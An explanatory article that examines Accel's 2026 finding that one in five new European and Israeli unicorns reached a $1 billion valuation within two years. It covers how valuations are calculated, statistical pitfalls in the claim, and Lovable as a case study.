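# One in Five New European Unicorns Reach $1 Billion Within Two Years

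## What was reported, and by whom

From 2023 on, 86 companies in Europe and Israel became unicorns, the technology industry's name for privately held, venture-backed companies valued at $1 billion or more. One in five of them reached that valuation within two years of founding, compared with 5% of the region's pre-2023 unicorns. Nearly a third did so within three years, compared with 12% of the earlier group. These percentages come from *Europe & Israel's founder factories*, a report that the venture capital firm Accel produced in mid-2026 with two data companies, Dealroom and Revelio Labs. The count of 86 comes from *AI is supercharging the timeline from founding to unicorn status* (Nolan, 2026), an article about the findings published in the magazine Fortune on 30 June.

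The 20% is a share of new unicorns, which are a tiny minority of startups. Four in five of the new unicorns took longer than two years, and about two thirds took longer than three. Nolan also says that the number of "ultrafast unicorns" has quadrupled since 2023, which is a separate claim from the fourfold rise in their share.

### One in five of what?

People often misstate the finding as "one in five startups". On Fortune's page, the body of Nolan's article has the correct version, as does the picture caption, which refers to "European unicorns". But the page's one-line description, the kind publishers write for search engines and social networks to display beneath a link, reads "One in five European startups now reach a $1 billion valuation". Someone who sees only the link may well come away with the wrong claim.

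The correct sentence describes how long companies that have already reached $1 billion took to get there. Changing that one word turns it into an incorrect claim about young companies' chances in general of getting there. Similarly, if a fifth of Olympic marathon finalists had taken up the sport within the previous two years, that would be striking, but a new runner could learn almost nothing from it about the odds of reaching the Olympics.

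A rough calculation shows that the popular version is wrong by a factor of hundreds. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 European Venture Report* (2026) counts around 11,000 venture-backed AI companies in Europe, nearly a quarter of all startups, which implies a total somewhere above 44,000. If one in five of those had reached $1 billion, Europe would have about 9,000 such companies. Accel counts just over 400 unicorns in the whole history of the industry in Europe and Israel, and 20% of the 86 recent ones is about 17. Dividing 17 by 44,000 would not give a proper success rate, because the startups are of many different ages.

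### Venture capital, rounds and valuations

Most businesses that need money borrow it or use their own profits. A young technology company often can do neither, since it has little to offer a bank as security and may lose money for years, but it can turn to venture capital. Dina (2026) explains in *Accel raised $3.5bn. Europe now gets the same fund as the US* that a venture firm invests in very young companies, often as their first backer, in exchange for part of the ownership. The company doesn't have to pay the money back. If it fails, the investors lose what they put in, and if it becomes very valuable, their shares do too.

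A venture firm raises a fund mostly from outside investors, buys stakes in startups, and returns the proceeds when those companies go public or are sold. Mukherjee, in *VC firm Accel raises $650 million to invest in AI, cybersecurity startups*, says a fund usually takes about three years to invest and lasts around 12 years in total. Venture firms therefore ask their backers for a new fund long before the old one's final results are known, when much of the evidence they can offer is the valuations of the companies they hold.

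Startups raise money in funding rounds, selling new shares to investors each time. The early rounds are called seed rounds, followed by Series A, Series B and so on. Usually one investor leads the round, negotiating the price and often writing the largest cheque, and others join on the same terms. In Europe, fewer than one in ten seed-stage companies go on to a Series A, according to the investment firm Antler's analysis of more than 81,000 rounds, covered in Tech.eu's *Antler research reveals Europe's unicorn boom is masking an early-stage funding crisis* (2026). With so few getting that far, it is very hard to see how one startup in five could be worth $1 billion.

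The valuation is calculated from the price of the shares sold in the funding round. Suppose a company has 80 million shares and sells 20 million new ones at $10 each, raising $200 million in cash. It now has 100 million shares, which at $10 each come to $1 billion. This total is called the post-money valuation because it includes the new cash, and the company becomes a unicorn on the day the round closes. A few investors have paid $200 million for a fifth of the company, and the calculation applies their price to everyone else's shares as well.

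Two features of this method affect any claim about speed. First, a company is counted as a unicorn from the date of a deal. A firm that could have justified a $1 billion valuation a year earlier, but had no reason to raise money then, will look slower than one that sold shares at the first opportunity. Second, the valuation stays in place until another transaction replaces it, however the business has done in between. Cowboy Ventures' *Welcome Back to the Unicorn Club, 10 Years Later* calls last-round valuations "an imperfect gauge" and warns that they probably inflate both the number of unicorns and their combined value.

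### Where the word comes from

Cowboy Ventures is the firm of Aileen Lee, the investor who coined the term "unicorn". In November 2013, Lee published a blog post on the technology site TechCrunch about unusually successful American companies. According to Cowboy Ventures, the firm had just started and wanted to know what the best investments of the previous decade had in common. It looked for venture-backed American startups that had grown to be worth $1 billion or more within ten years, and found 39 among the thousands that had received funding. The word "unicorn" was meant to convey how rare they were.

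Today's usage differs from Lee's. Of the original 39 companies, 62% had already gone public or been acquired, so a public market or a buyer had set their price. When Cowboy Ventures repeated the exercise in 2023, it found 532 American unicorns, 93% of which were still private and valued only on paper. Most people's definitions also omit the ten-year limit, though it shows what counted as fast in 2013. The average company on the 2023 list was seven years old, the same as a decade before.

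The word caught on quickly. Fortune's *The Age of Unicorns* (2015), published 14 months after Lee's post, already listed more than 80 companies, though it used broader criteria than Lee had. It also noted that neither Google nor Amazon had ever been valued at $1 billion as a private company. Amazon was still worth less than that when it went public in 1997. Google was worth far more when it went public in 2004, but no private funding round had valued it at $1 billion. Part of the growth in unicorns since then comes from companies staying private at sizes where earlier companies would have gone public.

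Accel's total for Europe and Israel uses an even looser definition than the one at the top of this section, because it counts companies that have passed $1 billion at some point. The founder factories report covers Skype, which has changed hands more than once, and Delivery Hero, which trades on the Frankfurt stock exchange. Neither is a unicorn in the strict sense today. This hardly matters for measuring how fast companies reached $1 billion, because what happens to a company later does not change the date it first got there. But it does mean that the "more than 400 unicorns" are not all private companies now worth $1 billion.

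### The three authors

Accel is an American venture capital firm that has been investing since 1983 and has had an office in London since 2000. Its early investments include Slack, Atlassian and CrowdStrike. When the firm raised its previous fund for the region, Mukherjee reported that it had backed more than 200 companies across 20 countries there and still held stakes in more than 100.

The speed at which companies become unicorns is a recent addition to Accel's series on "founder factories", its term for unicorns whose former employees start companies of their own. Nelis (2025), in *How Europe and Israel's Unicorns Have Helped Drive Growth*, presented the previous edition, which marked 25 years of Accel's London office. It counted over 360 unicorns, of which 281 had produced 2,027 startups. The Swedish payments company Klarna ranked first, with 66. Nelis's list of highlights did not include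 how quickly companies reached $1 billion. The 2026 edition counts more than 400 unicorns, 322 founder factories and over 2,300 startups, and Accel lists its finding on speed before these figures, under the heading "AI is supercharging unicorn creation".

Dealroom, which also worked on the 2025 edition, runs a database of startups, their investors and their funding. It is the likely source of the founding dates and valuations behind the percentages, since neither of its partners collects such data as a business. Dealroom and NATO Innovation Fund's *Defence, Security and Resilience in Europe* (2026) lists Accel among Dealroom's clients, alongside competitors of Accel such as Sequoia and Index Ventures. Dealroom has a reputation to protect because it sells to the whole industry, which is some reassurance, but it is not a disinterested party when it works on a client's report.

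Revelio Labs, the newcomer, collects data on people's careers. Aksu (2026), in *Who Is Building Europe's Unicorns?*, says Revelio matched a list of founders with its own profiles of individuals to find out where the founders had studied and worked before starting their companies. Its analysis covers 290 European unicorns, so the findings on founders rest on fewer companies than Accel's headline total of 400 or more. Revelio's data does not show how long a company took to reach $1 billion.

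### What Accel stands to gain

Accel invests in the kind of company that its report celebrates. In July 2025 it led a $200 million Series A for Lovable, a Swedish company whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. Lovable (2025) said the round came eight months after its launch and valued it at $1.8 billion. *Lovable Secures $200 Million Series A* (2025), from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company, confirms that Accel was the lead investor. The round made Lovable one of the unicorns minted since 2023, so Accel helped set the price of at least one company that its own report counts. This isn't improper, and any active investor in the region would be in the same position. But valuations are investors' judgements, and Accel is an investor presenting them as evidence of how well companies are doing.

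Accel has also gained from later valuations. Lovable raised money again in August 2026 at a valuation of $13.3 billion, and Sacra, which researches private companies, lists Accel as a returning investor in that round.

On 11 August, six weeks after the Fortune article, Accel announced that it had raised $3.5 billion worldwide. Dina reports that $800 million of this is for Europe and Israel, up from $650 million in the previous fund and equal to what Accel raised for the United States. Accel publicly made the same case as the founder factories report. Its *Our Enduring Commitment to Investing at the Earliest Stages* (2026) credits AI with "compressing the time it takes" to get from an idea to a large business, and the same five words appear in the report's introduction. With $800 million to invest in young companies in the region, Accel benefits if founders and the people whose money it manages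 believe that those companies can become very valuable very soon.

The press coverage did little to balance this. Accel gave the analysis to Fortune as an exclusive, and Nolan's sources on why companies are moving faster include two Accel partners, Matt Robinson and Zhenya Loginov, and Anton Osika, the chief executive of Lovable. Robinson also co-founded GoCardless, a payments company that appears in the report as a founder factory. All three know the subject first-hand but also benefit if the story is true.

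An author's stake in the result is probably not much reason to doubt the percentages themselves, because founding dates and large funding rounds are mostly public, and a competitor with a database could catch a crude error. Such an author has more freedom in choosing which figure to lead with, where to draw the line between "before" and "after", and what to name as the cause, so those choices deserve closer scrutiny.

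In the legal notice at the back of the report, Accel, Dealroom and Revelio Labs describe the information as believed reliable on the date of publication, but add that "accuracy cannot be guaranteed" and that readers should place no reliance on the contents. Financial firms attach similar language to almost everything they publish, and it is not a sign of any particular mistake. The three firms also accept no obligation to update the report, which matters more in practice because the published 20% will stay as it is even if some of the 86 companies later lose most of their value.

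To explain the figures, Accel argues that AI is shortening the time a company needs to reach $1 billion. It also argues that AI is changing who founds such companies, with more founders now coming from large technology firms and academic research.

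## How the one-in-five share is calculated

Accel's percentages are easier to judge as numbers of companies, which can be inferred by multiplying each percentage by the size of its group. The recent group has 86 companies, and only 17 would round to 20% of it. The all-time total for Europe and Israel is 402, so 316 companies became unicorns before 2023. Five percent of 316 is about 16, though 15 or 17 would also round to 5%. By this estimate, 17 of the 86 recent unicorns reached $1 billion within two years of founding, compared with about 16 of the 316 earlier ones.

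By the same arithmetic, 27 or 28 of the recent companies and about 38 of the earlier ones reached $1 billion within three years. The three-year share rose by a factor of about 2.7, compared with four for the two-year share, so Accel led with the cut-off that shows the steeper rise.

The 316 may be too low. Dealroom's *Europe and Israel's startup founder factories*, the 2023 edition of the same series, already counted 353 unicorns, and Axios' *European fintechs remain among top "founder factories" in the region* (2023) gave 358 that December. Too few companies became unicorns during 2023 to explain the gap, so either Dealroom changed its criteria or some companies have since dropped off the list. Companies can drop off under the general definition in Dealroom's *Glossary & definitions*, which describes a unicorn as a technology company founded since 1990 that is "currently valued, or previously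 exited at over $1B". A company that lost its $1 billion valuation before any sale or stock market listing no longer counts under that rule.

If Accel's report follows the same rule, the earlier group leaves out some failed companies, and a disproportionate share of those may have risen quickly during the boom and then collapsed. The old 5% would then be too low, but this can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 37 missing companies had reached $1 billion within two years, the earlier share would be 53 out of 353, or 15%.

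### Did the number of fast unicorns quadruple?

Nolan's other claim, that the total number of ultrafast unicorns has quadrupled, doesn't fit the percentages in the same paragraph. The share rose fourfold, but the inferred number of fast unicorns is almost the same in both groups, at 16 and 17. The region had therefore produced about 16 fast unicorns by the end of 2022 and about 33 by mid-2026, so the running total roughly doubled. It would have quadrupled only if 48 of the 86 new unicorns had been fast.

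The yearly rate did rise, to roughly five a year (17 companies in about three and a half years). The earlier 16 come to 0.7 a year if spread over the 23 years from 2000 to 2022, which would make the increase sevenfold. If they all date from 2010 or later, the earlier rate was 1.2 a year and the increase is fourfold. The yearly number may also have quadrupled within the recent period, for example from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. Nolan's sentence could loosely describe any of these increases, or the fourfold rise in the share.

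### Could it be luck?

With 17 companies in the numerator, each one is worth more than a percentage point. The usual way to express the uncertainty in a share is a 95% confidence interval, and the version known as the Wilson interval works well when counts are small. For a share p among n companies, with z = 1.96, its two ends are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

This gives about 13% to 29% for the recent group and 3% to 8% for the earlier one. The two ranges don't overlap.

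Confidence intervals like these are mostly used for samples, such as a poll of 1,000 voters, which may differ from the whole electorate. Accel and Dealroom tried to count every unicorn in the region. If they succeeded, the share was 20%, with no sampling error.

The interval is still useful for estimating the underlying chance that a new unicorn is a fast one. Suppose that conditions since 2023 gave every new unicorn the same chance, and that 17 out of 86 is one of many counts that could have resulted. Chances from 13% to 29% are then reasonably compatible with that count. If the chance had stayed at 5%, the expected number would have been four or five, and 17 or more would occur about once in a million such groups of 86.

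That makes pure luck a poor explanation, but the formula understates the uncertainty because it treats the companies as independent. Many of them share investors, and all of them raised money in the same few years, so a burst of enthusiasm for AI can raise a dozen valuations together. The formula also doesn't account for errors in the founding dates or valuations.

### Fewer slow unicorns

The share of fast unicorns can rise even if their number does not. Suppose 100 companies become unicorns in one period, 5 of them fast and 95 slow, so the fast share is 5%. If 5 are fast and 20 are slow in the next period, the fast share rises to 20% only because there are fewer slow unicorns. This is called a composition effect.

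Slow unicorns became much scarcer after 2021, a year when investors paid very high prices for technology companies of all ages. PitchBook's *Q1 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026) counts 631 new unicorns worldwide in 2021, 132 in 2024 and 197 in 2025. For Europe, IO+'s *Europe is breeding new tech unicorns at record speed* (2026) counts 23 new unicorns in 2023 and 2024 combined, and 42 between early 2025 and the first quarter of 2026.

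Other European counts are similar. Sifted's *2025's most prolific unicorn backers* (2025) lists 13 new unicorns in 2024. *VC Investment Rebounds for Germany-Based Start-Ups* (2025), from the German government's trade agency GTAI, cites 28 in 2025, based on a survey by the investment firm Atomico. The IO+ figures add up to 65, which is plausibly consistent with Accel's 86 once Israel and the spring of 2026 are included. They also suggest that about two thirds of the new unicorns "since 2023" reached $1 billion in 2025 or later.

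Calculating how much of the rise in the share comes from the missing slow unicorns also requires yearly numbers for the earlier period. If the number of new unicorns in Europe rose and fell in line with the number worldwide, the 13 in 2024 and 28 in 2025 imply roughly 60 to 90 in 2021. The table uses 75 and assumes that 5% of unicorns were fast in every period before 2023.

| Period | New unicorns a year | Fast | Slow |
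|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2022, with the 316 spread evenly | 14 | 0.7 | 13 |
| 2010–2022, if all 316 date from these years | 24 | 1.2 | 23 |
| 2021 alone (rough estimate, without Israel) | 75 | 4 | 71 |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | 25 | 5 | 20 |

The answer depends heavily on which row is used for comparison. Compared with the long-run averages, slow unicorns are about as common as before, and nearly all of the change comes from additional fast ones. Compared with 2021, the number of fast unicorns has barely changed, from four a year to five, while the number of slow ones has dropped by more than two thirds. The 2021 row is the least reliable, because money was so easy to raise that year that more than 5% of its new unicorns may well have been fast. If so, 2021 could have had as many fast unicorns as a typical year since.

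The slump in slow unicorns can't explain the whole rise in the share of fast ones. If fast unicorns had been as frequent before 2023 as after, and made up 5% of the total, the region would have produced about 97 new unicorns a year. At that pace, it would have produced all 316 of its unicorns in little more than three years, but they go back much further than that. Fast unicorns therefore seem to be more frequent than they were for most of the past two decades, though the slump in slow ones probably makes the increase look bigger than it is.

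The boom may also have helped some slow unicorns reach $1 billion sooner. A company founded in 2015 that was on course for a $1 billion valuation in 2024 could have obtained one in 2021, when investors were less demanding. This was not possible for a company founded in 2022. Some of the slow unicorns missing from 2023 and 2024 are therefore probably in the "before" column.

Splitting the data at 2023 adds to the problem. Accel chose that year because it is when "the mainstream generative AI era" arrived, which is a sensible reason. But 2023 also separates the biggest boom in the history of venture capital from the slump after it, so a before-and-after comparison reflects both the arrival of generative AI and the end of the boom.

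### Grouping by minting year or by founding year

Accel uses minting cohorts, which group companies by when they became unicorns, and measures how long each one took. The alternative is to use founding cohorts, which would show how many of the companies founded in a given year reached $1 billion within two years. That comes closer to what a founder or an investor would like to know because it includes the companies that never reached $1 billion, but nobody can finish the count for companies founded in 2025 until the end of 2027.

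Antler compares "rocketships", its term for companies founded since 2020 that are already unicorns, with unicorns founded earlier. It doesn't wait for slower companies founded since 2020 to reach $1 billion. In *Why Europe's 'Rocketship' Trend is Just Getting Started*, Klink (2026) counted 21 European rocketships at the end of 2025. They had taken an average of 2.2 years to reach $1 billion, against a historical average of 7.2. Tech.eu reports that by September 2026 there were 33 and the average had fallen to two years.

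Much of this gap comes from the method. A company founded in January 2021 was less than six years old in September 2026, so if it needs seven years to become a unicorn, it isn't in Antler's average yet. This effect, which statisticians call truncation, limits the newer group to companies that reached $1 billion quickly, while the older group also includes companies that took seven, ten or fifteen years.

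A made-up example shows how strong the effect can be. Each year's new startups eventually produce ten unicorns, one after one year, another after two, and so on up to ten years, so the true average is 5.5 years. Among startups from the last six years, the oldest group has produced six unicorns so far, the next oldest five, and the newest just one. Those startups have produced 21 unicorns in total, which took an average of 2.7 years. For startups from the last two years alone, the average is 1.3 years. The average is lower for newer startups even though every year's startups become unicorns at the same pace.

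Antler's figures follow the same pattern. Klink says rocketships founded after 2023 took an average of 1.7 years to reach $1 billion, a pace he calls "blistering". If "after 2023" means from January 2024, no company in that group could have taken more than two years, because the data stop at the end of 2025. The growing number of rocketships may also partly reflect Antler's fixed starting date of 2020, since each extra year gives the same companies more time to reach $1 billion and adds another year's startups.

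A fair test would apply the same limit to the older companies. Antler could count only those founded between 2013 and 2019 that had become unicorns by September 2019, and compare their number and speed with those of the 33 rocketships. That test may well show that European companies reach $1 billion faster today, but the difference between two years and 7.2 years doesn't measure how much faster.

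Accel's grouping avoids this problem because a company that became a unicorn in 2024 counts whether it was founded in 2022 or 2005. If Accel applied the age limit in Dealroom's definition, it would make the earlier group look slightly faster, because a company founded in 1990 or later that became a unicorn in 2000 can't have taken much more than ten years.

Minting cohorts have a different weakness because they depend on how many startups of each age exist. If investors had backed an unusually large number of new companies in 2023, more of the unicorns of 2024 and 2025 would be young, even if no company grew faster. This seems unlikely to explain Accel's result, since the number of pre-seed rounds in Europe (the small investments that come before a seed round) has fallen by 38% since 2021 and the number of seed rounds by 41%, according to Tech.eu.

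### How long the average unicorn takes

Averages from other sources are far longer than two years. McKinsey's *Deep tech's speed advantage* used PitchBook data on European countries and found that an ordinary technology company took seven years and 11 months to reach $1 billion. Deep-tech companies, which build on new scientific or engineering work, took five years and seven months. *25 is the new 30 when it comes to AI founders* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Antler's worldwide average of 4.7 years for AI companies, compared with about seven for startups historically.

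| Companies | Average time to $1 billion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| European, ordinary technology | 7 years 11 months | McKinsey |
| European, deep tech | 5 years 7 months | McKinsey |
| European, historical average | 7.2 years | Klink |
| European, founded since 2020 | 2.2 years | Klink |
| Worldwide, AI companies | 4.7 years | Lichtenberg |

Most of the difference between the two Antler figures for recent companies probably arises because the European figure leaves out every company founded before 2020. The two figures came out in the same month, and 61% of the European rocketships are AI companies. It would be surprising if European AI companies reached $1 billion more than twice as fast as those in the rest of the world.

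None of these averages contradicts Accel's 20%. Accel's share depends only on how many companies reached $1 billion within two years, while an average also depends on how long the others took, including those that took fifteen years. If the fastest fifth of the 86 took a year and a half, another 12% took two and a half years, and the rest took eight, the average would still be about six years. The typical new European unicorn therefore took longer than two years, even though an unusual number reached $1 billion within that time.

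McKinsey's deep-tech figure suggests another possible composition effect. If deep-tech companies make up more of the recent group, the group would reach $1 billion faster on average even if neither deep-tech companies nor others had sped up.

### When the clock starts, and who counts as European

The share counts 17 companies as reaching $1 billion within two years, so reclassifying a few would change it. It would fall to 16% if three of them turned out to have taken slightly longer, and rise to 23% if three companies just over the two-year limit turned out to be within it.

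A company's founding date can mean when the founders registered it, when they launched a product, or when a research project left a university and became a business. Lovable's eight months, for example, are counted from its launch and are not the company's age. For a university spin-out, counting from registration leaves out the earlier research, which may have taken years.

Some databases record only the year of founding, which makes "within two years" even vaguer. A company founded in 2023 and valued at $1 billion in 2025 would show a difference of two years, but the actual time could be as short as 13 months (December 2023 to January 2025) or as long as nearly three years (January 2023 to December 2025).

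The date a company reached $1 billion can also be uncertain, because Dealroom may estimate a valuation from benchmarks when the company doesn't announce one. Databases have to decide how to treat secondary sales too, in which existing shareholders sell to new ones and the company receives no money. Vestbee's *How many of Europe's unicorns are still worth $1B?* (2026) asks whether a valuation from such a sale should carry the same weight as one from a funding round.

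The figure also depends on whether Israel is included. Accel includes it, but McKinsey's list of countries does not. Granda and colleagues count 27 current unicorns in Israel, close to Germany's 29 and France's 30. If 11 of Accel's 86 companies were Israeli, in line with Israel's share of current unicorns, the figure for Europe alone could be 23% (if none of the 11 reached $1 billion within two years) or 17% (if four did).

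Many European startups are registered in the United States. Scroll.media's *More Than 10 European Startups Became Unicorns in 2025* notes that Lovable is registered in Delaware, although most of its team is in Sweden. A list based on legal registration would omit Lovable, and one based on current headquarters would omit companies that have moved to the United States. Accel avoids part of this problem by counting "European and Israeli-founded unicorns", wherever they are registered today. If the fastest companies are the most likely to register in or move to the United States, lists based on registration or headquarters would show a lower share than Accel's.

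Some European sources set the threshold at €1 billion instead of $1 billion, which is stricter whenever a euro is worth more than a dollar. At an exchange rate of $1.15 per euro, for instance, a company valued at $1.1 billion is a unicorn only under the dollar threshold. With a euro threshold, some companies would also become unicorns one funding round later, possibly more than two years after they were founded.

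### Why one database has 402 unicorns and another 175

*Imprese*, a report on PitchBook's European data by the Italian news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor, puts the number of European unicorns on 30 June 2026 at 175, a record. Accel's report is based on 402, more than twice as many. The two figures can both be right because PitchBook counts only current unicorns, while Accel's total includes former ones.

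PitchBook counts 175 European companies and 27 Israeli ones, or about 202 in the region that Accel covers. The remaining 200 must be companies that PitchBook no longer counts, or never counted as European. *Q2 2026 Global Unicorn Tracker* (Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins, 2026) shows how many companies leave the list worldwide. Since 2016, there have been 578 exits (stock market listings, acquisitions and buyouts), and another 245 unicorns have fallen below $1 billion. With 1,743 still active, roughly a third have left.

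If the same proportion held in Europe and Israel, 202 current unicorns would imply about 300 in all. That leaves around 100 to be explained by companies that moved their headquarters, exits before 2016, and differences between the databases in individual valuations.

PitchBook's list of "current" unicorns can also include companies that are no longer worth $1 billion. PitchBook removes a company for losing value only when the company raises money at a lower price, so one that has raised nothing since 2021 stays on the list.

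The databases also differ on the number of new unicorns. PitchBook recorded 18 in Europe in the first half of 2026, while Dealroom had counted 53 by the end of July, according to Vestbee, which puts Europe's long-running average at about one a week. Ten years at that rate would produce more unicorns than Accel counts in the region's whole history, so Dealroom's tally must use wider criteria than the founder factories report, which covers only venture-backed companies. The choice of list directly affects the headline share, which would fall from 20% to 15% if a wider list added 30 slow companies to the 86 and no fast ones.

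## How a company under two years old comes to be valued at $1 billion

There is a quick way to work out a post-money valuation without counting shares: divide the money raised by the fraction of the company that the new investors get. Suppose a venture firm pays $200 million for new shares that make up 10% of an invented company, 18 months old. The post-money valuation is

$200 million ÷ 0.10 = $2 billion

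Subtracting the $200 million of new cash leaves $1.8 billion, which investors call the pre-money valuation.

The firm invested only $200 million, and the other $1.8 billion comes from applying the price it paid per share to everyone else's shares. That $1.8 billion is probably too high, because new investors usually get rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a liquidation preference (the right to get their money back first if the company closes or is sold).

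The invented numbers are close to real ones. Granda and colleagues found that unicorns worldwide that raised money in the first half of 2026 took in a median of $200 million, at a median post-money valuation of $2 billion.

Sometimes investors buy far less than 10%. *Ominimo hits €1.4bn valuation two years after launch* (Dina, 2026) describes a Budapest car insurance company that raised €20.1 million in July 2026 at a valuation of €1.4 billion. The buyers, led by the venture arm of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, got about 1.4% of the company. If they had insisted on 10% for the same money, the valuation would have been €201 million. Ominimo's unicorn status rests on this small purchase, although the buyers had a working business to assess, since the company is profitable and sells insurance in four countries.

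### Pricing a company with little or no revenue

Buyers can value an ordinary business from its profits, but few startups have any. Investors in young software companies often start instead from annual recurring revenue (ARR), which is current subscription income scaled up to a year. A company whose customers paid $2 million in subscriptions last month has an ARR of $24 million. If investors have recently paid 30 times ARR for similar companies, that suggests a valuation of $720 million. Fast growth makes a high multiple easier to accept, because if ARR doubles over the next six months, the same $720 million will be 15 times ARR.

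When a company has no revenue, founders and investors can start negotiating from how much money it needs. The founders estimate their costs for the next year or two, the investors say what share of the company they want in return, and dividing the costs by that share gives a valuation. If investors agree to fund a startup that needs $5 million in return for a fifth of it, the startup is valued at $25 million. On the same terms, a research lab that needs $1 billion for computing is valued at $5 billion. The lab's valuation is 200 times as high because its plans cost 200 times as much.

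Investors may accept such a high valuation because a single very large success can make up for many failures. Someone who buys at a $5 billion valuation and sees a 95% chance of losing everything needs the company to be worth $100 billion in the remaining 5% of cases to break even on average. The company would actually have to be worth even more, since later funding rounds shrink the investor's percentage stake and the money is tied up for years.

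Outcomes of that size now have precedents. OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in early 2026, and Nolan reports that Anthropic's reached $965 billion in May, five years after its founding. An investor who gave a new lab a 1 in 150 chance of matching OpenAI's valuation could justify valuing it at more than $5 billion, based on expected value. Granda and colleagues write that a few frontier AI labs now "set the valuations others reference".

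The trouble with this reasoning is that nobody can tell one chance in 150 from one in 1,500, and the second would support a valuation of less than $600 million. With so little evidence to constrain it, the price depends a lot on how many investors want to take part and how afraid they are of missing out.

Accel's Matt Robinson told Nolan that in AI, the first company to seriously address a market tends to become the dominant one, and that the window for doing so is short. If that is right, an investor who waits for a few years of accounts may find that the leading company has become much more expensive. But this justifies a high price only for the eventual winner, and early investors can't be sure which company that will be. In Tech.eu's *From Lovable to ElevenLabs*, Marius Meiners, a co-founder of the AI startup Peec AI, talks of working on ideas that might have 50 competitors. If investors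 valued many of those 50 as the winner, most of the valuations would be too high.

### How fast the valuation has to rise

Most startups that reach a $1 billion valuation do so over several funding rounds. The step-up is the ratio of a company's valuation in one round to its valuation in the previous round. For unicorns that raised money in the first half of 2026, Granda and colleagues found a median step-up of 2.2 and a median of one year between rounds.

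Suppose a company raises its first round on the day its founders register it, then raises again after one year and after two, with a step-up of 2.2 each time. To reach $1 billion at the third round, it needs

first valuation × 2.2 × 2.2 = $1 billion

which gives a first valuation of about $207 million. If the founders take six months to raise their first round, only one more round fits in before the company's second birthday, and the first valuation has to be about $455 million.

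The first valuation needed depends on how the step-up is defined. Analysts often compare the post-money valuation of one round with the pre-money valuation of the next, which excludes the new cash. If the 2.2 step-up is measured this way and the company sells 10% of itself in each later round, its post-money valuation rises by a factor of about 2.4 each time, and a first valuation of $167 million is enough to reach $1 billion.

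Market conditions matter much more than this. According to PitchBook, the median step-up for unicorns was 2.6 at the peak in 2021, 1.4 in 2023 and 2.1 in 2025. With one year between rounds, a company would have needed a first valuation of $148 million at the 2021 rate and $510 million at the 2023 rate. The recovery since 2023 has therefore more than halved the first valuation a company needs, even if companies perform no better than before. For AI companies in early 2026, the median step-up was 2.4, with less than a year between rounds. If "less than a year" means eight months, three step-ups fit into two years, and a company could start at $72 million.

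These medians cover only companies that were already unicorns and that raised money. Of the 1,743 active unicorns in PitchBook's data, 614 had raised money in the previous 12 months. A typical unicorn's valuation doesn't grow 2.2-fold every year, and PitchBook's figures are of little use for understanding how a startup gets from $30 million to $300 million.

Smaller companies can also rise much further in one round. Hark had the steepest rise in PitchBook's data for early 2026, with a new valuation 151 times its previous one. Blitzy and SendCutSend each rose by a factor of 30. All three were still worth less than $7 billion afterwards. So the $207 million is best understood as the starting valuation for a company whose value rises at an ordinary pace for a successful unicorn, and a company that starts lower has to rise faster.

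### Bigger early rounds

Companies on a path to becoming unicorns are raising larger seed rounds than they used to. In their first-quarter tracker, Granda and colleagues put the median at $20 million in early 2026, up from $7.5 million a year earlier.

If investors get 20% of the company in each of these rounds, the implied valuations are $100 million and $37.5 million. Three step-ups of 2.2 take the first company past $1 billion. The second reaches only $878 million after four, so it needs five. At one round a year, the larger seed round saves two years.

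PitchBook offers two possible explanations for why one in five new European unicorns reach $1 billion within two years. More companies may be capable of becoming worth that much, or the threshold may have become easier to reach because investors are writing larger cheques. PitchBook doesn't choose between them, but points out that a company starting with a large seed round needs to gain less value to reach $1 billion.

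The $20 million figure needs some caution because PitchBook published it on 5 May 2026, at most a few months after companies had raised their first-quarter seed rounds. Very few of those companies could have shown by then that they would become unicorns. If PitchBook counted only those that had already passed $1 billion, the median would lean heavily towards companies with enormous seed rounds and would be a weaker guide to what ordinary promising startups receive.

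A count of new unicorns can't show which explanation is right, because both predict more of them. *Europe's AI boom fuels unicorn surge* (Grace-Curran, 2026) cites PitchBook data showing that 11 European companies raised money at valuations above €1 billion in the first months of 2026, a period that included the strongest quarter in almost four years. It would be more informative to know how much revenue companies have when their valuations pass $1 billion, and whether that amount is falling.

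Inflation has also lowered the threshold a little in real terms. US consumer prices have risen by roughly 40% since Aileen Lee coined "unicorn" in 2013, so an equivalent threshold today would be about $1.4 billion. This can explain only a small part of the change in speed, because a company whose valuation grows by a factor of 2.2 a year goes from $1 billion to $1.4 billion in about five months.

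Individual companies provide some evidence for both of PitchBook's explanations. Some passed a $1 billion valuation after their sales grew very rapidly, and others did so before they had anything to sell.

### Lovable: fast revenue

Lovable grew out of GPT Engineer, a free tool that Anton Osika built in mid-2023 while working at another startup, Depict. Stanoev (2025), in *Lovable*, says that Osika and Fabian Hedin, a former colleague, founded the company that November. They tried twice to launch a commercial version in the spring and summer of 2024, but neither attempt attracted much interest.

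Lovable raised its first money in October 2024, when its product was still called GPT Engineer. The investment firms Hummingbird and byFounders led the $7.5 million round. Tech.eu's *Lovable raises $7.5M for GPT Engineer* (2024) mentioned hundreds of paying users. The size of the round happens to match PitchBook's median seed round for early 2025. Lovable needed two more rounds to reach $1 billion, whereas a company whose valuation rose at the usual pace from a median seed round would need five.

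The change came with the third launch, in late 2024, which had a new name and a more complete product. According to Stanoev, annual recurring revenue reached $4 million within four weeks, $10 million within two months and $17 million by late February 2025. That month, the venture firm Creandum led a $15 million round. By May, annual recurring revenue was $50 million. In July, Accel led the $200 million round at a valuation of $1.8 billion, which gave the new investors about 11% of the company.

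Stanoev gives no valuation for the February round. If those investors got 15% to 20% of the company for their $15 million, Lovable was worth $75 million to $100 million, and its valuation rose by a factor of 18 to 24 over the next five months.

Investors could compare Lovable with other companies that sell AI tools for writing software. The table uses Stanoev's figures for three of them, together with Lovable's own.

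| Company | Price put on the company | ARR | Price ÷ ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackBlitz, maker of Bolt | $700 million (January 2025) | $40 million for Bolt (March 2025) | 18 |
| Anysphere, maker of Cursor | $9 billion (May 2025) | $500 million (June 2025) | 18 |
| Windsurf | $3 billion (May 2025) | $100 million (April 2025) | 30 |
| Lovable | $1.8 billion (July 2025) | $50 million (May 2025) | 36 |

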